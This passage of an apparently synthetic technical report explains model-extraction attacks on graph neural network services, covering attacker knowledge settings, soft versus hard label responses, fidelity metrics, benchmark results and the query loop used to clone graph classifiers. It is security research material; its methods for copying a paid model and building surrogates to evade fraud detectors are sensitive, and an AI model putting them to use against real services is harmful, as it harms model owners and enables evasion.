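# Model-stealing attacks on graph neural networks: how a deployed classifier is copied through queries, and the defences

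## Graph classifiers and what it means to copy one

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of things and the links between them. Online shops use such models to recommend products, banks to flag fraudulent payments, and drug researchers to predict how a molecule will behave. The owner of a good model often keeps it on a server and sells access, so that customers can send a graph and get a prediction back. In model extraction, or model stealing, an attacker uses that service to build a copy. The attacker sends graphs, records the predictions, and trains a second model on the pairs until its predictions are close to the original's. The attacker does not need to see the owner's training data or the numbers inside the model.

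How hard this is depends a good deal on what the model takes in and what it gives out, so the mechanics come first.

### How the network computes an answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety in Graph Machine Learning*, write a graph with $N$ nodes as two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the links. It has $N$ rows and $N$ columns, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 if none does. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, and the row lists that node's properties as numbers. Take ethanol and ignore its hydrogen atoms. Two carbons and an oxygen remain, in a chain. If the first feature means "carbon" and the second "oxygen", the molecule becomes

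$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network works on these matrices in rounds of message passing. In round $k$ every node $v$ collects the current vectors of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ and combines them with its own:

$$m_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big),\qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(m_v^{(k)}, h_v^{(k-1)}\big)$$

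The starting vector $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's row in $X$. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ links of it and nothing beyond.

A model that labels whole graphs needs one more step, because it has to turn many node vectors into one. This is pooling. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity*, use the plain mean,

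$$h_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} h_v$$

and a final layer then converts $h_G$ into a probability for each class.

One round is easy to do by hand for GraphSAGE, a common type of graph neural network. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) gives an averaging rule for it, in which a node's new vector is the mean of its own old vector and those of its neighbours. The example leaves out the learned weights and nonlinear function that a trained network also applies. Dimethyl ether is a good comparison because it has the same three heavy atoms as ethanol, but with the oxygen in the middle.

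| Node | Ethanol, start | Ethanol, after one round | Ether, start | Ether, after one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | (0, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Mean of all three | (2/3, 1/3) | (13/18, 5/18) | (2/3, 1/3) | (5/9, 4/9) |

Before the round of message passing, pooling gives both molecules the same vector because it only counts atoms. After the round, the vector's first number is about 0.72 for ethanol and 0.56 for the ether. The two differ only because message passing has added information about how the atoms are connected. A final layer that labels a molecule an alcohol when that number exceeds 0.65 would classify both correctly.

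Types of graph neural network, or backbones, differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours. GraphSAGE can average them, as above. GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight each neighbour deserves. GIN, the graph isomorphism network, adds the vectors up, so that one carbon neighbour and three carbon neighbours leave different traces, which an average would hide. The oldest of the four in common use is GCN, the graph convolutional network. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, write a two-layer GCN in one line:

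$$f(A,X) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big)$$

$\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix after adding 1 to each diagonal entry, so that each node keeps its own vector, and rescaling by the nodes' numbers of links. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. Training uses the owner's data and computing time to set the weights $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$.

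### A node in a shared graph, or a graph on its own

The two-layer formula has no pooling step because it is for a node classifier, which labels each node of one large graph. The standard example is Cora, a network of scientific papers in which the model assigns each paper to one of seven classes using its words and citations. A graph classifier takes many separate graphs and gives each a single label.

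This difference matters to an attacker because a node's answer depends on its surroundings. A second round of averaging on ethanol gives the first carbon the vector (5/6, 1/6), so the oxygen two bonds away already affects how the model represents that carbon. In a social network, the surroundings are other people's accounts. DeFazio and Ramesh (2019), in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, describe how this makes copying harder. To get a new answer, the attacker has to change the graph itself, by adding accounts or by altering profiles and links, and each change takes effort and looks odd when repeated. A change may also reveal nothing, since a few new nodes in a close-knit community often leave the predictions unchanged. At the edge of the region the attacker controls, the labels depend on nodes the attacker cannot see. DeFazio and Ramesh assumed full control of everything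 within two links of one node, and estimated that this would take about 10,000 cooperating users on a real social network.

Part of this trouble comes from the transductive setting, in which a model learns on one fixed graph and labels only that graph's nodes. Inductive models also handle nodes and graphs that were absent from training. Shen and colleagues consider inductive services, to which the client sends a node together with its neighbourhood. The attacker therefore supplies the neighbourhood in the query and no longer has to tamper with anyone else's graph.

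A graph-level query is self-contained. When someone sends ethanol to a toxicity classifier, the answer depends only on the model and the ethanol graph. One query does not affect the next, so an attacker can move a single bond, query again, and know that any change in the answer came from that bond.

The difficulty becomes obtaining suitable graphs. Anyone can open accounts on a social network, but realistic protein graphs are expensive. Zhu and colleagues cite AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, as a case where an attacker could hardly collect data like the owner's. Their attacker therefore starts with 10% of a dataset's real graphs, or in one case 1%, and generates the rest.

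### Target, surrogate and two scores

The deployed model is the target (many papers call it the victim), and the attacker's own model is the surrogate, or clone. If the service returns only the predicted class, such as "toxic", the output is a hard label. If it returns a probability for every class, such as 0.7 toxic and 0.3 harmless, the output is a soft label. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier attacks for assuming no hard limit on queries, when in practice the limit can be severe.

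In nearly all work on stealing graph neural networks, copying a model means copying its behaviour. Wu and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the surrogate performs like the target, even if its weights or architecture differ. Other researchers have tried to recover the architecture or the training settings, and an attacker can find the exact parameters of very simple models by solving equations.

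Two numbers measure how well the copying went. For a set $\mathcal{G}$ of test graphs with true labels $y_g$, a target $M_T$ and a surrogate $M_C$, Zhu and colleagues define

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} I\big(M_C(g) = y_g\big),\qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} I\big(M_C(g) = M_T(g)\big)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth, and fidelity compares it with the target, mistakes included. Here are ten invented test molecules, each toxic (T) or harmless (H):

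| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H | H |
| Target | T | T | H | H | H | H | H | T | T | H |
| Surrogate | T | T | H | H | H | H | H | T | T | T |

The target classifies five of the ten correctly. The surrogate agrees with the target on nine, so its fidelity is 0.9, but it is right on only four, so its accuracy is 0.4. It is a very good copy, though useless as a toxicity test. A flawless model would have an accuracy of 1.0 and a fidelity of only 0.5.

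A surrogate's fidelity limits how far its accuracy can differ from the target's, because one model can be right where the other is wrong only on inputs where they disagree. With a target of accuracy $t$ and a surrogate of fidelity $f$, the surrogate's accuracy must lie between $t-(1-f)$ and $t+(1-f)$. A faithful copy of a poor model is therefore also poor. In *GraphIP-Bench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a target to sort proteins into six enzyme classes and got 24.8% accuracy, where blind guessing would give about 17%. One attack copied it with 92.2% fidelity, so that surrogate's accuracy cannot have been above 32.6%.

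A surrogate can also reach high fidelity without learning anything. If a target classifies nine out of ten graphs as "toxic", a surrogate that always predicts "toxic" has a fidelity of 0.9. A weak target that mostly predicts one or two classes would be easy to copy for the same reason, which could matter for the enzyme result.

### What a copy is worth

Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker, each concerned with a different score. An attacker who wants the product itself aims for accuracy. Collecting data and training a model cost money, and Wu and colleagues note that platforms such as Amazon SageMaker let owners license the result for a fee. Where the owner charges by the query, the thief pays only for the queries used to build the surrogate, which can then be queried for free. A competitor could also resell the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues add that a copied drug-discovery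 model may also leak some of the laboratory knowledge that went into the original.

The second kind of attacker wants a model to practise on, and so needs fidelity. A fraudster with a faithful surrogate can look for a pattern of payments that the real detector will accept, without sending it hundreds of suspicious trial payments. The surrogate can also help with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. For these uses the copy should repeat the target's errors, because the attacker hopes to exploit them. Zhu and colleagues therefore report only fidelity.

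Still, fidelity on ordinary test graphs is only a rough guide to this second use. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the target on one input in ten, and the disagreements probably cluster near the boundary between classes, where an evader searches for inputs. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that, in ownership tests, two models can agree on ordinary queries and still respond differently to the unusual inputs that an owner keeps secret.

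### A short history

DeFazio and Ramesh posed the problem for node classifiers in 2019. They reached roughly 80% fidelity on Cora and on Pubmed, a second citation network, and left graph classification as future work. Wu and colleagues, in a paper that circulated from 2020, sorted attackers into seven types by what they know, and their surrogates matched the target's answer on 84 to 89% of inputs. Shen and colleagues objected that both studies unrealistically gave the attacker access to the target's training graph, and attacked inductive node classifiers instead. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues attacked models that classify whole graphs, and they say they were the first to explore model stealing for graph classification. That looks right for purpose-built attacks, but a watermarking paper by Haiming Wang and colleagues that year also extracted graph classifiers to test its watermark, according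 to the description of its set-up in *GraphIP-Bench*. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) extended the attack to large pretrained graph models. The researchers in these experiments attacked models they had trained themselves on public data, so the results show what extraction can do in a laboratory but do not show how often anyone does it to a paid service.

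### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in the experiments. The five graph-level datasets come from *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020), a collection of more than 120 datasets for testing models on whole graphs. The sizes for the first four come from Zhu and colleagues, for PROTEINS from *Omni-Granular Ego-Semantic Propagation for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022), and for Cora and Computers from Zhao and colleagues.

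| Dataset | What the model labels | Graphs | Classes | Nodes per graph | Edges per graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENZYMES | a protein, by type of enzyme | 600 | 6 | 33 | 62 |
| NCI1 | a compound, by its effect on lung cancer cells | 4,110 | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| COIL-DEL | a picture converted into a graph, by the object in it | 3,900 | 100 | 22 | 54 |
| TRIANGLES | an artificial graph, by its number of triangles | 45,000 | 10 | 21 | 33 |
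| PROTEINS | a protein, as enzyme or not | 1,113 | 2 | 39 | 73 |
| Cora | each paper in a citation network | 1 | 7 | 2,708 | 5,278 |
| Computers | each product in a network of joint purchases | 1 | 10 | 13,752 | 252,737 |

(Graph-level sizes are averages. Zhu and colleagues count every edge twice, once in each direction, and the table halves their figures.)

TUDataset remains a standard test bed, and *Path-Based Gradient Boosting for Graph-Level Prediction* (2026) still uses it, but it has known faults. *State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023) cites an analysis of 54 graph datasets by Ivanov and colleagues, which found that some contain structurally identical graphs with different labels and some are too small for models that need a lot of data. The first fault hurts accuracy more than fidelity. A graph neural network gives identical graphs the same prediction,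 so it must get at least one wrong when their labels differ, but the target and surrogate can still agree on both.

The small size of the datasets is a more serious problem. Zhu and colleagues train the target on 80% of each dataset, which leaves at most 120 graphs for testing on ENZYMES. Changing the prediction on one graph therefore changes the fidelity by at least 0.8 percentage points, so differences of two or three points between attacks are not very reliable without repeated runs.

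### The GraphIP-Bench protocol

Attacks are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own data, query budget and assumptions about the attacker. Zhao and colleagues built GraphIP-Bench to make them comparable, and many of this report's figures on defences come from it. It runs twelve attacks and twelve defences on ten node-classification graphs, from Cora up to a citation network of 169,343 papers. In eight of the graphs, most links join nodes of the same class, a property called homophily, while in the other two fewer than half do. Three of the attacks work without any real data. Five of the defences try to prove ownership, and the other seven alter the answers or look for suspicious queries.

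The rules are the same for every method. Each dataset is split into four separate parts, for training, validation, testing and queries. The query budget is 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 times the size of the test set. On CoauthorCS, a network of 18,333 researchers, a budget of 300 queries falls between the two smallest of these. Most results are averages over three runs with different random seeds. The default target is a small GCN with 16 hidden units, and some experiments use GAT or GraphSAGE instead.

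The benchmark first runs attacks against undefended targets. It then tests the defences separately for lost accuracy and for whether the owner can verify the model. Finally, it runs every attack against every defended target and checks whether the owner's evidence still appears in the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues call this last measure watermark survival, and earlier studies mostly lacked it.

Under uniform rules, no method gets the tuning its inventors gave it. Zhao and colleagues compared their versions of the twelve attacks with the closest published figures, and eleven came within 14 percentage points. That is good enough for ranking methods under one set of conditions, but less useful for judging how well an attack works at its best.

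The benchmark includes only a small side test of graph classifiers, on ENZYMES and PROTEINS at one budget, 0.25. It runs six attacks on an undefended target and on targets protected by five defences (six according to the accompanying text). All six attacks were originally designed for node classifiers, and none is among the three that Zhu and colleagues designed for whole graphs. Zhu and colleagues also use larger targets, with three layers of 128 units. ENZYMES is the only dataset that these two main sources on stealing graph classifiers share, and they have no attacks in common.

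## What the attacker knows and what the service returns

An attacker may start with a large piece of the target's own graph or a few hundred separate records. The service may return a single class name or hundreds of numbers per query. Papers that report similar fidelity often differ on both counts, so a fidelity figure means little without this information.

### Seven kinds of attacker

Wu and colleagues classify attackers of node classifiers by which of three things they have: the features of some nodes in the target's graph, the links of that graph, and a shadow graph, which is a separate graph from the same domain, such as another community in the same social network. An attacker may have any combination of these, which gives eight cases. Wu and colleagues built an attack for seven of them and left the eighth, in which the attacker has none of the three, as an open problem. The target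 answers each query with a hard label.

The combinations correspond to real situations. An attacker who opens accounts in a credit network sees the profiles and transactions of those accounts, which is Attack-0. An attacker who obtains leaked profiles without the transactions is limited to Attack-1. Attack-2 applies where friend lists are public but profiles are private.

| Attack | Features | Links | Shadow graph | Fidelity, Cora | Fidelity, Citeseer | Fidelity, Pubmed |
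| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | yes | around queried nodes | no | 0.896 | 0.848 | 0.890 |
| 1 | yes | no | no | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.857 |
| 2 | no | whole graph | no | 0.809 | 0.602 | 0.728 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 0.790 | 0.714 | 0.818 |
| 4 | yes | around queried nodes | yes | 0.790 | 0.736 | 0.837 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 0.807 | 0.727 | 0.818 |
| 6 | no | whole graph | yes | 0.791 | 0.731 | 0.813 |

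(Citeseer, like Cora and Pubmed, is a citation network. The attacker controls about a quarter of the nodes in Attacks 0 to 2 and about a tenth in Attacks 4 to 6. For Attacks 3 to 6 the target is a different model, trained on only part of the network.)

Wu and colleagues report 84 to 89% agreement in their abstract, but that range fits only the attack in the top row. The other six attacks reach 60 to 86% agreement.

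In Attack-0 the attacker knows who the neighbours of a queried node are, but not their features, and has to make them up. Wu and colleagues do this by averaging. If an unknown node $v$ has $n$ known neighbours one link away and $m$ known nodes two links away, its invented features are

$$x'_v = \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{x_j}{D_j} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{x_j}{D_j}$$

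where $D_j$ is the number of links that node $j$ has, so that a node connected to everything counts for little, and $\alpha$ sets how much the nearer nodes matter. Take $\alpha = 1$ and two known neighbours, one with features (1, 0) and two links, the other with features (0, 1) and four links. The unknown node gets (1/4, 1/8). The trick adds between one and three points of fidelity over leaving the neighbours out, which on Citeseer and Pubmed is about as much as the results vary between runs or less. It also relies on neighbours resembling each other, as they mostly do in citation networks.

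Attack-2 has the opposite gap. The attacker knows every link but no features, and gives each node an identity number instead: node 1 becomes (1, 0, 0, …), node 2 becomes (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. The feature matrix is then the identity matrix, and the two-layer GCN reduces to

$$f(A) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big)$$

with one row of $W^{(0)}$ for every node. The surrogate memorises a vector per node of this particular graph. It can relabel the nodes that the target labels, but it has no row for a new one, so as a stolen product it is of limited use. On Citeseer and Pubmed it also agrees with the target less often than a plain neural network that reads the features and ignores the links (0.632 and 0.761).

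The Attack-3 row is the most informative because, as Shen and colleagues point out, this attack sends the target no queries. The attacker trains a GCN on the shadow graph with that graph's own labels, and the resulting model still agrees with the target on 71 to 82% of test nodes. Two competent models of the same task agree mostly because both are right. An extraction attack should have to beat this baseline, and some barely do. Attack-4 adds the target's responses for a tenth of the nodes, along with those nodes' features and links, but fidelity stays at 0.790 on Cora and rises by only two points on Pubmed.

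Attack-0 beats Attack-4 by ten points on Cora, even though the attacker in Attack-4 knows more. Attack-0 collects more than twice as many answers from the target and trains the surrogate only on those. Attack-4 also uses the true labels of the shadow graph, so the surrogate learns to be right in places where the target is wrong. The targets differ too, so the table doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

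Attack-0 also gets far more answers than the owner had labels. The owner trained the Cora target on 140 labelled papers, while the attacker gets answers for a quarter of Cora, or about 677 papers. On Pubmed the owner had 60 labels and the attacker gets roughly 4,900, about eighty times as many, so the attack ought to do well.

Zhao and colleagues varied the same kinds of knowledge in GraphIP-Bench, giving each attack features only, links only, both, or no real data. Their strong data-driven attacks did almost as well with only features or only links as with both, and collapsed only when they had neither. That conflicts with Wu and colleagues' Citeseer results, where the attack loses 25 points without the features. The benchmark covers ten graphs and Wu and colleagues only three, so its result probably generalizes better, but Attack-2 shows that a crude substitute for the missing features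 or links can weaken an attack considerably.

### Graphs the service keeps and graphs the client sends

Wu and colleagues' setting is transductive, so the client in effect only names a node, and the target model computes the prediction from its own copy of the graph around that node. In the inductive setting, the client supplies that part of the graph. Whether a setting is transductive or inductive depends more on how the owner trains and serves the model than on its architecture. GCN's weights have the same size whatever the graph, even though papers often call it transductive. Attack-3 works only because the attacker can train these weights on one graph and use them on another.

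Shen and colleagues attack inductive graph neural networks. They split each of six datasets at random, with 20% of the nodes for the target, 30% for the attacker's queries and 50% for testing. A Type I attacker has the features of the query nodes and the links between them, while a Type II attacker has only the features. A Type II attacker could be someone who crawls user profiles on a social network that hides its friend lists. It could also be an insider at a company that keeps profiles in one department and relationships in another, who works in the first department and wants the model that both trained together.

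Combining the two types with three kinds of response gives six scenarios. The service may return a soft label, an embedding, or only a node's position on a two-dimensional map. An embedding is the vector of up to 256 numbers that the network computes for a node before its final layer. The map is drawn with t-SNE, a visualization method that places similar vectors close together. The table gives fidelity with GraphSAGE as both target and surrogate.

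| Dataset | Type I, map | Type I, soft label | Type I, embedding | Type II, map | Type II, soft label | Type II, embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBLP | 0.748 | 0.884 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Pubmed | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.928 | 0.941 |
| Citeseer | 0.707 | 0.909 | 0.914 | 0.712 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| Coauthor | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.801 | 0.976 | 0.965 |
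| ACM | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Amazon | 0.741 | 0.916 | 0.941 | 0.743 | 0.931 | 0.954 |

Missing links hardly matter here. With soft labels, Type II does better than Type I on five of the six datasets. Other targets show exceptions. For a GIN target on Amazon that returns embeddings, fidelity drops from 0.846 with Type I to 0.734 with Type II, though the Type II results vary a lot between runs.

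Shen and colleagues compare their attacks with Attack-3 on Pubmed. Their attacks reach fidelities of 0.898 to 0.924 and Attack-3 reaches 0.818, so they conclude that querying the target helps. It probably does, but the comparison is uneven because the minimum possible agreement between a target and a surrogate rises with their accuracies. If those accuracies are $t$ and $s$, both models are right, and therefore agree, on at least $t + s - 1$ of the inputs. Shen and colleagues' GIN target has an accuracy of 0.924 and its surrogate 0.875, so their agreement must be at least 0.799. In Attack-3, the accuracies are 0.806 and 0.799, so the minimum is 0.605.

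### How an attacker builds the missing links

To connect a set of nodes that have no links, Shen and colleagues first link each one to the $k$ nodes with the most similar features, with $k = 24$, and then improve the graph with an existing method called IDGL. The first step works badly on its own because the result depends on the choice of $k$ and of the similarity measure, and some nodes end up with far too many links.

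IDGL learns the links and a classifier together. It trains a GraphSAGE model to classify the nodes on the current graph, which gives every node a new vector. It compares these vectors in pairs, using eight differently weighted versions of cosine similarity, and forms a new graph from the pairs that score highest. Then it trains again on the new graph. The quantity it minimises is a sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}}$$

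in which the second term discourages links between dissimilar nodes, nodes with no links, and graphs with too many links. At the end, Shen and colleagues keep only the links that score above 0.99. The target takes no part in any of this, so the reconstruction uses up no queries.

Shen and colleagues compared different ways of supplying the graph's links, using Citeseer and a GAT target that returns embeddings. The surrogate reached 41.1% accuracy with random links, 73.7% with plain nearest-neighbour links, 87.9% with links generated by IDGL, and 87.7% with the real links. They suggest that IDGL's links matched the real ones because real graphs contain noise and gaps, while IDGL's graph is tuned for classification.

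Tuning it takes labels, however, and they assume the attacker already has labels for the query nodes. An attacker without labels would first have to query the target for some, using whatever poor graph was available.

In Attack-1, the attacker also invents the links, using a related method, LDS, which looks for links that help a classifier do well. On Cora, this gives a fidelity of 0.825, compared with 0.590 for a network that uses no links. Attack-1 still falls three to nine points short of Attack-0, where the attacker knows the real links. Shen and colleagues' attackers lose almost nothing, probably because they work in the inductive setting. There, the attacker uploads the invented graph and the target labels that same graph, so its answers are true examples of how it behaves on it. In Attack-1, the target answers from its own graph, and the surrogate has to learn to reproduce those answers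 from a different, invented one.

The same reasoning applies to whole graphs. The target also classifies molecules that the attacker has made up, so the attacks of Zhu and colleagues can use synthetic queries. These queries must include the links, since a list of atoms without bonds would not distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether.

### Queries that use more of the graph than the attacker has

If the client has to send a node's surroundings, the attacker can send only the surroundings they know. Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) argue in *Dagger* that researchers have often ignored this limit. They write that, with few exceptions among the inductive attacks, the published code runs the target on the full graph and passes the attacker the answers for the queried nodes. They name the code of Wu and colleagues and that of CEGA, an attack that picks its queries over several rounds. The attacker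 never sees the rest of the graph but gets labels as good as if they had sent it, so the attack looks stronger than it would if the target saw only what the attacker could send.

Song and colleagues therefore restrict each query to the induced subgraph, which keeps a link only if the attacker holds the nodes at both ends. They allow the attacker 5% of the nodes, which leaves very few links on a sparse graph. A typical Cora paper has about four links, and if the attacker's nodes are a random sample, the chance that all four neighbours are missing is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. Most queries are then single papers with no citations. On Computers, where a product has about 36 links on average, the chance that a typical product loses all its links is only 16%.

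Song and colleagues found that the target's accuracy on the queried nodes generally fell as they gave it less of the graph. On Cora and Pubmed, including a node's few surviving links did not reliably improve the labels, and sometimes made them worse than sending the node alone. They think this is because most of the surviving neighbours belong to other classes. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for the full graphs, in which about 80% of a node's neighbours share its class, so the cause may be something else, such as the target not having been trained on nodes with so few links.

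The returned labels are also lopsided. With a GAT target, the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to 45 to 1 on Cora and 70 to 1 on Computers, far more than in the true labels. With another backbone, one of Cora's seven classes never appeared in the returned labels, so a surrogate could not learn that class from them.

Whether full-graph access is unfair depends on the service. A social network that classifies its own users runs the model on its full graph, so someone who controls a few accounts benefits from the rest of the graph without seeing it. Wu and colleagues' arrangement is a reasonable model of that kind of attacker. The criticism is much stronger against papers that claim to attack an interface to which clients upload graphs. It is unclear how much full-graph access inflates the reported results, because Song and colleagues' comparison of attacks does not run the same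 attack with both kinds of access.

Attacks on graph classifiers largely avoid the problem, because their queries are self-contained.

### What the answer gives away

A hard label carries little information: at most one bit for a two-class dataset such as NCI1, and at most 6.6 bits for the 100 classes of COIL-DEL. A soft label also shows how close the decision was. If a target rates one molecule 0.51 toxic and another 0.99 toxic, it returns the same hard label for both, so the attacker can't see that a small change to the first molecule would probably flip its label.

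Researchers disagree about which kind of answer to expect from a service. Zhu and colleagues assume hard labels because, they say, most services return only a category. Shen and colleagues suggest that embeddings are common when clients want to build their own model on top of someone else's, and that maps are common in visualisation tools.

Shen and colleagues use one procedure for all their responses. They train the surrogate's network so that its output $\hat{h}_v$ for each of the $n$ query nodes lands close to the response $r_v$, by minimising the average distance

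$$\mathcal{L}_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\lVert \hat{h}_v - r_v\rVert$$

and then freeze that network and train a small classifier on top. The classifier needs class labels, and an embedding or a map does not contain any, which is the other reason why they assume that the attacker has labels already. Some of the fidelity in their table may therefore come from those labels, and from the query nodes outnumbering the target's training nodes by three to two, more than from the responses.

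In their table, a soft label of three to eight numbers does nearly as well as an embedding many times longer. Embeddings lead by at most 2.5 points, and soft labels are slightly ahead on Coauthor. Maps are clearly worse on most datasets, by up to about 20 points, though they are just as good on ACM. Returning class probabilities instead of embeddings would therefore protect the owner very little.

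Evidence on hard labels is mixed. Song and colleagues recount that DeFazio and Ramesh got higher fidelity from hard labels than from soft ones. GraphIP-Bench includes three variants of an attack that uses no real data. On the Computers graph at the smallest budget, the variant trained on soft labels reached 67.5% fidelity and the one trained on hard labels reached 43.9%. A third variant, which also uses hard labels but trains two surrogates that have to agree with each other, reached 72.9%, so a better training method can apparently make up for much of what a hard label leaves out. At the next budget, the gap between the first two variants widened to about 45 points, though Zhao and colleagues describe the plain hard-label variant as an outlier on dense product graphs like this one. The results come from three runs and vary by roughly 5 to 20 points, and the order of the two better variants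 reverses between the two budgets.

A service can also reveal more about its model by explaining its predictions. Explanations of graph predictions usually mark the atoms, bonds or features that influenced the result most. Some use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. If a score were a simple weighted sum, $s(x) = w \cdot x$, its gradient would be $w$, so one explanation would reveal every weight in the model. A network built from ReLU units behaves like a weighted sum within each small region of its inputs, so a gradient reveals the effective weights for that region. Wu and colleagues cite an attack by Milli and colleagues (2019) that uses gradients at carefully chosen inputs to extract a two-layer ReLU network. For a graph classifier, a gradient over the adjacency matrix would estimate the effect of adding or removing every possible bond,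 which an attacker would otherwise have to test one query at a time. The attacks of Wu, Shen, Zhu and Song and their colleagues don't use explanations, so their fidelity figures may understate what is possible against a service that offers them.

### The wrong backbone

The attacker also has to choose a type of network for the surrogate, usually without knowing what the owner used. Zhu and colleagues normally assume that the attacker knows the backbone, and dropped the assumption for one experiment on COIL-DEL, the dataset of pictures converted into graphs. These are the fidelities for MSA-AUD, the strongest of their three attacks when the backbones match:

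| Target | GraphSAGE surrogate | GCN surrogate | GIN surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphSAGE | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| GCN | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GIN | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Against a GraphSAGE target, a GIN surrogate loses about half the fidelity and a GCN surrogate more than half. Against a GCN target, a surrogate with a different architecture loses six to eight points. One possible reason is that many implementations of GraphSAGE apply separate weights to a node's own vector and the average of its neighbours' vectors, while a GCN mixes them in fixed proportions before applying any weights. If Zhu and colleagues used such a version, their GraphSAGE surrogate could roughly imitate a GCN by setting the two weights alike, but a GCN could not imitate GraphSAGE. COIL-DEL would make this worse, since a node's features are its position in the picture, and averaging positions blurs them.

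An architecture mismatch has a much milder effect at the node level. Shen and colleagues tried all nine target and surrogate pairings of GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE and concluded that the attacker does not need to know the architecture. With soft labels and a GraphSAGE surrogate, fidelity on Pubmed is 0.924 against a GraphSAGE target and about 0.90 against the other two. The worst case is a GIN target on Amazon, where fidelity is 0.778, compared with 0.916 for a GraphSAGE target. Zhao and colleagues likewise found in GraphIP-Bench that a mismatch makes extraction less effective but does not prevent it.

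The number of classes probably explains a good part of the difference. Suppose two models each label half the graphs correctly and make their mistakes independently. With two classes they agree half the time, because whenever both are wrong they give the same label. With 100 classes their wrong answers are spread over many labels, so they agree only about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues' datasets have three to eight classes, and their targets are right on at least 84% of nodes, so different backbones agree simply because they are right. Zhu and colleagues' attacker also has less information, with hard labels and 10% of the real graphs, while Shen and colleagues' attacker has soft labels and 30% of the nodes.

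A mismatch in backbones does more harm when queries include little of the graph. Song and colleagues trained targets with different backbones on the same data and measured how often their predictions agreed. On isolated nodes from the Computers dataset, some pairs agreed only 51% of the time, and agreement rose steadily as the queries included more of the graph. An attacker whose queries include little of the graph therefore gets answers that depend heavily on the target's backbone. This cannot explain the result on COIL-DEL, where every query is a complete graph.

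Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the backbone secret as a simple and effective defence. In their table it looks weak for a GCN target, and they tested it only on COIL-DEL. A wrong guess about the backbone would probably reduce fidelity less on two-class molecules, where even a surrogate trained on a few real graphs reaches over 80% fidelity when the backbones match. The attacker can also try several backbones without extra queries, by using the target's answers to train a GCN, a GIN and a GraphSAGE surrogate and holding back a few hundred answers to test which agrees with the target most. A few hundred are plenty to distinguish agreement of 0.66 from 0.29.

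## The extraction loop and queries the surrogate is unsure about

An attacker who has only a few real graphs soon runs out of new ones to send to a service that returns only class names. Zhu and colleagues therefore make more by editing the real graphs. In their MSA-AU attack, the edits are meant to produce graphs that the current surrogate cannot classify with confidence.

### The loop

The attacker first sends the seed graphs, which are the few real ones, to the target and records the label of each. The graphs and their labels form a pool, and the attacker trains a first surrogate on it. Then the rounds begin:

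1. Make one new graph from each seed graph.
2. Send the new graphs to the target.
3. Add them and their labels to the pool.
4. Train the surrogate on the whole pool.

Zhu and colleagues run the extraction loop for 20 rounds. Their three attacks differ only in the first step, where MSA-AU changes a graph's edges, MSA-AD mixes two real graphs, and MSA-AUD does both.

In each round, the attacker edits the original seed graphs, not the graphs edited in earlier rounds. The changes therefore don't accumulate, and the pool grows by the same number of graphs each time.

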